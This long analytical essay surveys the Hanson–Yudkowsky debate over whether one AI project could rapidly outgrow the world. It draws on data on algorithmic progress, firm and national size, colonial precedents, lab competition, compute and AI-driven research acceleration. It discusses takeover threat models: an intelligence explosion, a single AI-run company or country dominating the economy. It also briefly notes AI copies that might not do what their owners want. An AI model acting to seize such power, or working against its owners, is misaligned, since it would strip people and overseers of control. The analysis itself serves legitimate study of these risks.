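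Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the modest difference between humans and chimpanzees. If a small change in design produced a species that can do science, a small change in the design of an AI might also bring a very large gain. Yudkowsky (2017) recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Hanson answered that this was a one-time gain from letting knowledge accumulate through culture. An AI trained on human writing already has much of that knowledge, so a project could not expect the same gain. But even on Hanson's account, humans left the other primates far behind, and chimpanzees never gained the same advantage because they could not copy it.

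In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI puts some of its mental work into making itself better or faster, and the improved AI does more work. The question is whether each round of investment makes a larger one possible.

He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second.

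Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI progress. If k is below 1, each improvement makes the next one so much harder that progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. He roughly attributed this second view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above 1, the first AI to reach that point improves explosively.

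Yudkowsky had two main reasons for expecting a high k. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not become steeply harder to produce. Humans also developed agriculture, science and computing without being able to use the gains to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. He called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and evolutionary time is a rough substitute for research effort. A high k would not determine who benefits, because many projects whose AIs had similar returns could all take off together.

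### One large system or many services

Tasks, like innovations, can be lumpy. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, such as translation, image recognition and the testing of other systems, instead of a single agent. Each service's job would be too narrow to give it any reason to take over the world. Learning to do a task and doing it would also be separate services.

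Hanson pointed out in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that his argument was about the size of innovations, while Drexler's was about how much efficiency people lose by splitting a broad job among separate services. Drexler's critics thought the loss would be large. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that in deep learning, one system trained on a whole task had repeatedly beaten systems built from parts. He expected services to come first and a single general agent to later outperform them at most tasks. Peter McCluskey worried that having people check each step of an AI's search for a cancer cure might delay the cure by hours or months, which could tempt others to use a unified agent.

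Hanson compared these critics to people who once expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. He also wrote that beginners overestimate how easy it is to make large software systems without much structure, and that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure. He suggested that if large AI suppliers are the danger, governments could remove rules that favour large technology firms, such as regulations with high fixed costs.

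Shah's prediction has been more accurate so far. A single general model can now translate, recognise images and write programs, jobs that separate products used to do. Drexler's picture still partly holds, because developers add tools to these models and divide work among many copies. Several companies sell general models, so the breadth of a model does not imply a single supplier.

### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

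In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single neural network, with no hand-designed features or human examples, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side. The program became stronger by discarding the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. One laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design, without buying specialised components from a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI needing to improve itself.

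Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman results on particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. He doubted that finding the last missing tool would let one team beat the rest of the world. He thought the complexity of the most capable broad systems would be better evidence.

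That was a fair answer in 2017. Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so a program can practise millions of games without interacting with the outside world. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo looked like a lump, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. But his test has since gone against him. Kokotajlo, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, wrote that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. They combined a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power, and beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task.

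### General methods and hand-built parts

Hanson's other four reasons concern architecture, the high-level design of an AI system. He made the empirical claims that architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that proposals for new architectures were increasingly rare, and that hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms. He also compared brains to things like cities or ecosystems, in which a large amount of capable detail matters more than the overall plan.

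Since 2012, neural networks trained on large amounts of data have displaced systems whose rules and features programmers wrote themselves. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about one such hand-built system, Cyc, a long-running attempt to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, concludes that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc and that Hanson had partly conceded this by 2011. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers of current systems use a variety of techniques, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

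Hanson's claim about hardware has held up well, since growth in computing power made much of this progress possible, but his claim that architecture matters only modestly has not. A year after his book appeared, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. His claim about rare proposals is harder to judge, because researchers have suggested many alternatives while the leading labs have mostly kept to variations on the transformer.

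The analogy with cities is partly right. A trained model contains an enormous amount of detail, but the training process puts it there. Hanson argued that a small team could not build the thousands of good modules a general AI would need, but that argument is much weaker if nobody has to build them individually. The history also only partly supports Yudkowsky. He emphasised insight and self-improvement, while much of the progress came from spending more on methods that other companies could also use.

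### Measuring the size of the steps

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is close to the study Hanson had asked for. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, the researchers removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

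They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Because its advantage grew with scale, they extrapolated it to the computing budgets of 2023. In the revised version of the paper, the total gain is about 3,360 times.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
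|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale, so two successive tenfold gains count twice as much as one. On these figures, progress was very lumpy, with two changes accounting for 88 per cent of it. But *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the study extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond its own experiments. The study's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small innovations or better data might account for the difference.

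The paper also shows how a smooth trend can conceal a jump. It considers a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type. The efficiency of this series rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because the newer type has the same twofold advantage over them at every size. Steadily growing budgets can therefore make one old discovery look like a series of new ones.

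Studies that start after the transformer find smaller steps. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the published methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gains from data came from wider collection and better filtering, which resembles the incremental engineering Hanson expects. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

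Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), examined a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Most new records in the contest's medium-sized version were only modest improvements. He estimated that progress at this scale, with the data held fixed, was about 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026. But a contest with small models of fixed size can't reward a discovery that helps only at large scale, so these results are compatible with rare large jumps elsewhere.

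### A jump for the field and a jump for one project

A large advance puts one project ahead only while others cannot use it. Google published the transformer, which made the largest algorithmic gain of the period available to the whole field. The transformer's value was also hard to see at first. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so its discoverers may not recognize its value.

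Reasoning models such as o1 first appeared as a jump in capability at one company. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. After their initial training, the two models predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

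In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commentator nostalgebraist looked at each company's trend separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which gave it the lead for a while. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole had not sped up twice, so nostalgebraist asked whether the same advance had reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, the advance was large enough to change which company led, but it reached a competitor within about a year.

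AI progress at the frontier appears to come in small steps. From March 2025 to March 2026, each new record on Epoch AI's capability index beat the last by less than three points. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set records during that year.

OpenAI's data contain a more abrupt change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well 13 of the company's models predicted unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the measure had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be a measurement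 artefact, though its author doubts this.

A company's models can improve in a large jump, without a sudden discovery, if the company releases the results of many small steps together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, hypothesized that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that one of the new models brought together two years of research.

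Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with large computing budgets gain far more than small ones do from advances that help more at larger scale. This makes the scenario Hanson originally criticized, a surprise win by a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources, less likely, and it widens the gap between the largest companies and everyone else. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is evidence that a smaller company can still find large efficiency gains. Magic reported matching a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computing, for roughly half a million dollars. However, Magic compared its results with openly available models, and the largest companies do not publish their best training methods.

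## Why no firm or nation has come to own the world economy

Companies have made large efficiency gains many times, but none has gone on to own the world economy. Hanson thinks this history should guide what people expect from AI. In the podcast interview *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson and Hanania (2023) discussed firms as "superintelligences" that already exist and improve only slowly. An aircraft maker, for example, can design and build an airliner, which no person could do alone.

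The economists compare AI projects to firms and nations, which can do far more than any single person and can spend their gains on becoming even more capable. Thousands of firms and nations have had the chance to do so over several centuries, and none has outgrown all the others combined. The economists argue that AI projects resemble them in the respects that matter, so people should not expect an AI project to outgrow the rest of the world either.

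In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson began the 2008 debate by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reading the business plan of an invented company, UberTool. The company would spend millions on a set of tools that help improve each other, and would keep the main improvements for its own staff. It would operate openly only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. He could not recall a small team that had suddenly gained power in this way, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be any more believable.

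Yudkowsky disputes the resemblance, answering that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains, and that even farming was too low a standard. He would compare a self-improving AI in size only to the origin of life, when one self-copying molecule became the ancestor of everything alive.

The failure of so many firms to take over the world economy is also weaker evidence than it seems. A company can hire more engineers and buy them better tools, but it can't redesign their brains. Every firm in history has worked under this limit, so their failures aren't independent tests of what would happen without it.

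### How large the largest have become

Britain started the Industrial Revolution and ruled the largest empire in history. Yet by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain itself produced only about 9 per cent of world output around 1870, when its share peaked. The United States produced about 27 per cent in 1950, while much of Europe and Asia was still recovering from the war. Its share today is about 15 per cent at common international prices, the measure Maddison used, or about a quarter at market exchange rates.

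Firms are far smaller. The right measure of a firm's size is value added, which is its sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services, because sales alone would also count its suppliers' work. Walmart had sales of about $680 billion in its 2025 financial year, but the goods it sold cost it about $510 billion. Its value added was therefore at most $170 billion, or about 0.15 per cent of world output. Walmart's share would have to grow more than 300-fold to reach half of world output.

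### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson does not think growth is always steady. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. The estimates come mainly from population size, because people lived close to subsistence for most of that time. He found that three eras of steady growth fitted the data well, each with a growth rate more than a hundred times that of the one before.

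| Era | Output doubles every | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million years ago |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The industrial figure is the rate that growth would eventually reach. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributed to a slow change from farming that was still under way. A doubling every 6.3 years would mean growth of more than 11 per cent a year, and the world economy has stayed far below that.

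Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, extended the pattern. He counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so another transition might be due. If it made growth 60 to 250 times faster, as earlier ones had, he expected the economy to double every week to every month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months; a starting doubling time of 6.3 years fits his range better. He thought machines with human-level intelligence were the most likely cause, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries pays for human work.

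The evidence for the pattern is thin. Hanson conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a statistical model of long-run growth, pointed out that any curve fits such data unless the model also describes how the errors behave. A forecast based on two or three past transitions should also have a very wide margin of error.

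These eras matter for the singleton question because each transition began with a particular group. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a post from June 2008, Hanson asked how much those groups had gained, measured mainly by their descendants. He wrote that everyone alive descends from populations that at times numbered at most a few thousand. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, and the rest came from locals who learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of the people alive today descend from them, which would make their gain less than threefold.

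He gave three possible reasons for this decline the next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*. One is that groups in later eras had less time to displace others. If a generation lasts 25 years, the foraging economy took about 9,000 generations to double and the farming economy about 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. A group that keeps its advantage for a fixed fraction of a doubling therefore has fewer generations to outbreed its neighbours.

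Another reason is that information came to leak more easily. If groups can't learn from each other, a new method spreads only when the people who have it replace those who don't. Once the others can copy it, they survive. Hanson also thought that groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, much less than Western Europe gained on outsiders. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, far less than if an AI in a basement took over the world.

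The argument about generations could work against him. He acknowledged that it depends on how long a generation lasts, and software can copy itself in minutes. If the economy doubled every month and an AI population could double every day, each doubling of the economy would span about 30 AI generations, nearly as many as in the farming era.

Leaks can also be slow. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, output per person was about 5 times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times higher today. The choice of measure matters too. Hanson had noted that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants. A reader of his post objected that the important inequality is in power. By 1914, European states and the countries their settlers founded ruled most of the world's land. The singleton debate is about control, and people who survive a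 transition and have many descendants may still have lost control of their own country.

### What has kept firms and states from growing further

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation of why there are limits to a firm's size. A company that needs an engine part can make it or buy it. Buying it means finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing a contract. Making it means managing more people and processes, which becomes harder as the company grows. The company should expand until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying the result from another company. The same reasoning explains why large firms exist, and it implies that anything that makes management cheaper should make firms larger.

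A large part of the cost of managing is agency costs, which are what owners lose because the people acting for them pursue other aims. A manager might hire too many assistants to look important, or hide bad news until after a promotion. In his 2023 post *AI Risk Again*, Hanson proposed roughly gauging the problem by the rents leaders collect, meaning the extra gains they get from their position at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He thought these rents were higher in non-profits and publicly traded companies than in private ones. Political and military leaders also take rents, and sometimes seize whole countries in coups.

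Successful firms also attract imitators. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and helped set up a successful water-powered mill in Rhode Island. Antitrust law may restrain a firm that stays ahead. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split into 34 companies. No such law binds states, but they can form an alliance against one that grows too strong, as they repeatedly did against Napoleon's France.

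Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about many of these limits. During their 2008 debate, Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. They included leaks, antitrust policy and firms' need for each other's products, all of which narrow the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added some factors of his own, stressing how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a better version of itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart's team had not.

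### Small groups that did displace others

Humans are the clearest counterexample. A small population with somewhat different brains spread across the world. The other hominids, like chimpanzees, could not copy this advantage, and they died out. Hanson answers that those conditions no longer hold, because people now share information worldwide.

Colonial conquest is harder to dismiss, because it happened during the farming and industrial eras and the losers could learn. The English East India Company was a private trading firm, yet by the early nineteenth century it controlled much of the Indian subcontinent, which by Maddison's estimates produced about a sixth of world output. It gained control without first outgrowing India economically, by hiring Indian soldiers, paying them with Indian tax revenue, and allying with some local rulers against others. Comparing shares of output would therefore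 have given little warning of the conquest.

The company's history also shows that a state with more force can stop such a firm. The British parliament gradually tightened its control over the company, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories and kept the empire for itself.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes the worst outcome of human-level AI as a small human elite owning the AI and no longer needing anyone else's labour. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme, and treats colonialism as its closest precedent. He also mentions the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, whose skill with the sword became nearly worthless against conscripted peasants with rifles.

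Conquerors in the Americas and elsewhere had advantages that an AI project might lack, such as diseases to which the local people had no immunity. They also usually faced societies that had little time to copy their weapons or unite against them. The precedents are therefore most relevant if one project's AI is far better than any other and the change happens quickly, and less relevant if several AI companies with similar systems compete. Ordinary people could still lose out in that competition, whichever company won.

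### Companies staffed by copies

If agency costs are a major limit on the size of firms, a company whose workers all want the same thing could grow much bigger. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly any mental work, would make such companies possible. Every worker could be a copy of an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. The copies would have no reason to hide information from each other, fight for promotion or deceive an auditor.

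Large companies already have an advantage in many industries because of high fixed costs or networks that become more useful as more people join. Dai added that monopolies in different industries could gain by merging. Suppose, for example, that one company makes all batteries, at a cost of $20 each, and another makes all phones, with the battery as its only cost. At a price of P dollars, customers buy (100 − P) million phones. Each company sets the price that earns it the most. The battery maker charges $60 and the phone maker charges $80, so customers buy 20 million phones and the two companies together earn $1.2 billion. If they merge, the most profitable phone price falls to $60, customers buy 40 million phones, and the merged company earns $1.6 billion.

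Human managers could make the same saving, but the extra cost of running a larger organisation reduces it. Without that cost, Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* ends with a forecast that some countries might nationalise all their productive resources, put one AGI in charge, and outcompete countries that refused to do so.

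Rohin Shah, who had doubted Drexler's picture of many separate AI services, found this argument compelling for AIs that do what their owners intend. But he thought existing laws would stop companies from taking over in this way, so he worried more about authoritarian governments. Dai replied that countries restrain monopolies partly because monopolies make their economies less efficient, and that if AI reversed this effect, economic rivalry between countries would favour the giant firm. Shah asked how this rivalry would work, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear. Dai answered that it would lose military and diplomatic power and eventually have little influence.

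Dai also gave a reason to be cautious about his own theory. Many people in the West wanted to adopt Soviet planning when it seemed likely to outperform Western markets. The theory that central planning would be more efficient turned out to be wrong, and Dai was making a similar prediction from theory.

Shah's other objection concerned communication. In the large companies where he had worked, the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, though his aims did not conflict with the company's. Dai proposed dividing the company into units run like separate firms, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah later agreed that agency problems probably mattered more than communication. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had told him that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", without saying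 which other factors he had in mind.

Friedrich Hayek's criticism of central planning suggests one reason why no firm or nation has come to own the world economy. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is about to fail or which customer will wait a week, and prices summarise it for people who will never meet. Copies of an AI could report such things honestly, but something would still have to combine billions of reports. AI would make this easier, perhaps much easier, so Hayek's point is a reason to expect very large companies to keep some internal markets. It is only a weak reason to expect companies to stay small, since one owner can hold all the divisions that trade in those markets.

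Dai's more important assumption is that the AIs are loyal, meaning that they reliably do what the chief executive wants. If developers fail to achieve this, copies might still cooperate well with each other, but the agency cost between the AIs and their owner could be larger than any today. Progress in alignment therefore makes Dai's giant firm more likely, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that alignment and competition will together protect people.

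### How a country could pull away

The economic record also comes from a time when growth rates did not rise with the size of an economy. If two countries both double their output every 30 years, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio indefinitely. Forethought's model of a fully automated economy gives each isolated country the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's initial output, t is time, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

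A footnote in the newsletter edition of Forethought's essay explains how a modest lead could become overwhelming. Suppose one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow by 3 per cent a year. The smaller country is about 14 years behind. If both later follow the same accelerating path, the smaller country stays 14 years behind, but output doubles more and more times within that gap.

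| Output doubles every | Leader's output compared with follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 7 years | 4 times | 80% |
| 3.5 years | 16 times | 94% |
| 2 years | 128 times | 99% |

Copying the leader's technology would remove most of the leader's advantage. If it cut the follower's delay from 14 years to two, the leader's economy would be only twice the size of the follower's once both were doubling every two years.

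Davidson thought the United States might pass half of world output, the share it would need to outgrow its trading partners. He based this on Britain, whose share he said had grown eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and an eightfold increase in that ratio would raise the US share to about 72 per cent. The same increase would give China about two-thirds. On Maddison's figures, however, Britain's share grew eightfold only if the count begins around 1500, long before the first factories. From 1700 to 1870 it roughly tripled, and a similar increase would bring the United States to about half.

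The leading country might also hesitate to give up foreign suppliers. Davidson considered a sudden end to trade that cut every country's output to a third. The countries' relative sizes would not change, and if output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. He thought a gradual separation was more plausible. The leader could use the threat of separation to demand terms that let it keep growing faster, but it would need firm control over what its own companies sell abroad.

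An alliance that tried to outgrow the rest of the world would risk breaking up. Davidson imagined 100 people who each control 1 per cent of output. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against anyone starting the process. Davidson thought a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of the country from breaking away.

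A temporary lead might also become permanent. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead could stay ahead after technology stopped improving. Davidson was unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of that energy, since the others would have good reason to resist.

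Kokotajlo went further in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay. He thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it began rapidly improving AI years, or perhaps only months, before anyone else. This would require other countries not to attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo, which is a lot for a small country with an enormous new advantage to count on.

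### Which limits AI would remove

AI would most directly remove the limits that come from employing people. A company could add skilled workers as fast as it could buy chips, and improve them all at once. It would also lose fewer secrets to departing employees. A commenter on Dai's post quoted a similar point from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that an AI has no disgruntled staff for a competitor to poach or bribe. If alignment works, agency costs inside the firm would fall steeply. By Coase's reasoning, firms would then grow larger, and the small size of today's largest companies would be a poor guide to how large an AI company could get.

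Factories, mines and power stations would still take time to build, and most would still belong to other owners. Governments could still tax, break up or seize a company as long as they had more force than it did, but they might choose not to. Carvalho describes governments that exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they fear falling behind a rival state. The companies then buy up industries such as energy and logistics, and become part of the national security system. He sees competition policy as one of the main remedies, but a government that depends on an AI company for its defence has a strong reason not to apply it.

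Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether AI would also weaken imitation. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* had raised the question in 2008, pointing out that farming and industrial methods were hard to hide, while a company can keep a program's code on its own server.

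## How far ahead the leading AI developers have been

There are now several years of evidence on how quickly AI companies catch up with each other. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that if AI developed as energy and transport did, he would expect many competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability at similar prices. He would also expect those abilities to rise gradually, no faster than customers could put them to use. A developer that moved ahead should then soon lose most of its lead.

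A small gap between developers today is consistent with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views, because developers could be close together for years before a local intelligence explosion. As AI takes over more of the research, Hanson would expect the gap to stay small, while Yudkowsky would expect one developer to pull away.

### How long rivals take to catch up

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors needed about a year to match it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was one of the first models to do so. The next large advance spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

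R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average. That average includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Both estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026.

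The lead has also changed hands. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated, and again after both had, which let it take the lead OpenAI had gained in 2024. Counting Google DeepMind, at least three companies have been at the front since then. This fits Hanson's forecast of close competition, although three companies are few for a market of "many competing suppliers".

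Revenue has grown even faster than ability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple each year relative to OpenAI's. Todd asked whether Anthropic could sustain that growth once it earned most of the industry's revenue. A company with more revenue can buy more computing power and extend its lead, but at these growth rates a smaller company can also quickly overtake a larger one.

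If AI progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend for Anthropic's models at 29 points a year on a capability index that combines many test results, compared with an earlier rate of about 15. A rival three months behind would have trailed by about four points at the old rate and would trail by about seven at the new one.

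### Who holds the computing power

Computing power is much less evenly spread than ability. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch used satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

That is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers can draw 170 megawatts, 18 per cent of the estimated 946 at Colossus 2, so they provide about two-fifths as much computing per megawatt. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

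China's supply of chips is a larger problem than any one site. AI chips need a fast kind of memory, and Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would make its total output roughly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 but its advantage per gigabyte to rise to nine times, which would still make its output about 100 times Huawei's.

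The Council on Foreign Relations, which argued for keeping American export controls on chips, concluded that even if Huawei's output rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. It also estimated that American exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Trade could therefore close much of the gap, as Hanson's argument about specialisation implies, but governments can block that trade.

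A large advantage in hardware has not produced an equally large lead in models. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans, and the owner of the largest data centre does not have the best model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by attributing most of the growth in ability in recent years to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

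By a rough calculation, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A Chinese company with access to the whole site could therefore complete a training run of that size, if it knew how to make the run as efficient as Anthropic's. It would still have much less computing power for experiments, and Kaplan considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The leading companies' advantage would depend more on what they know and how many ideas they can test than on the size of a single training run.

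### How much AI speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

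This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also depends on which models the analysis includes. The first three rows below are METR's figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the last is dprkay's own fit to METR's chart.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
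|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, then a steeper trend | 1.63 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". People were still directing the work in October 2026.

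The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 per cent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so their employer has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If labour and research computing both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI came from the two rising in equal proportion, AI labour would account for 44 per cent of the whole acceleration. Computing power would account for another 36 per cent, and a rival cannot copy computing power as it can copy an idea. Tadepalli's objection therefore lowers the estimate of what AI contributed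 but doesn't make the leader's advantage any easier to match.

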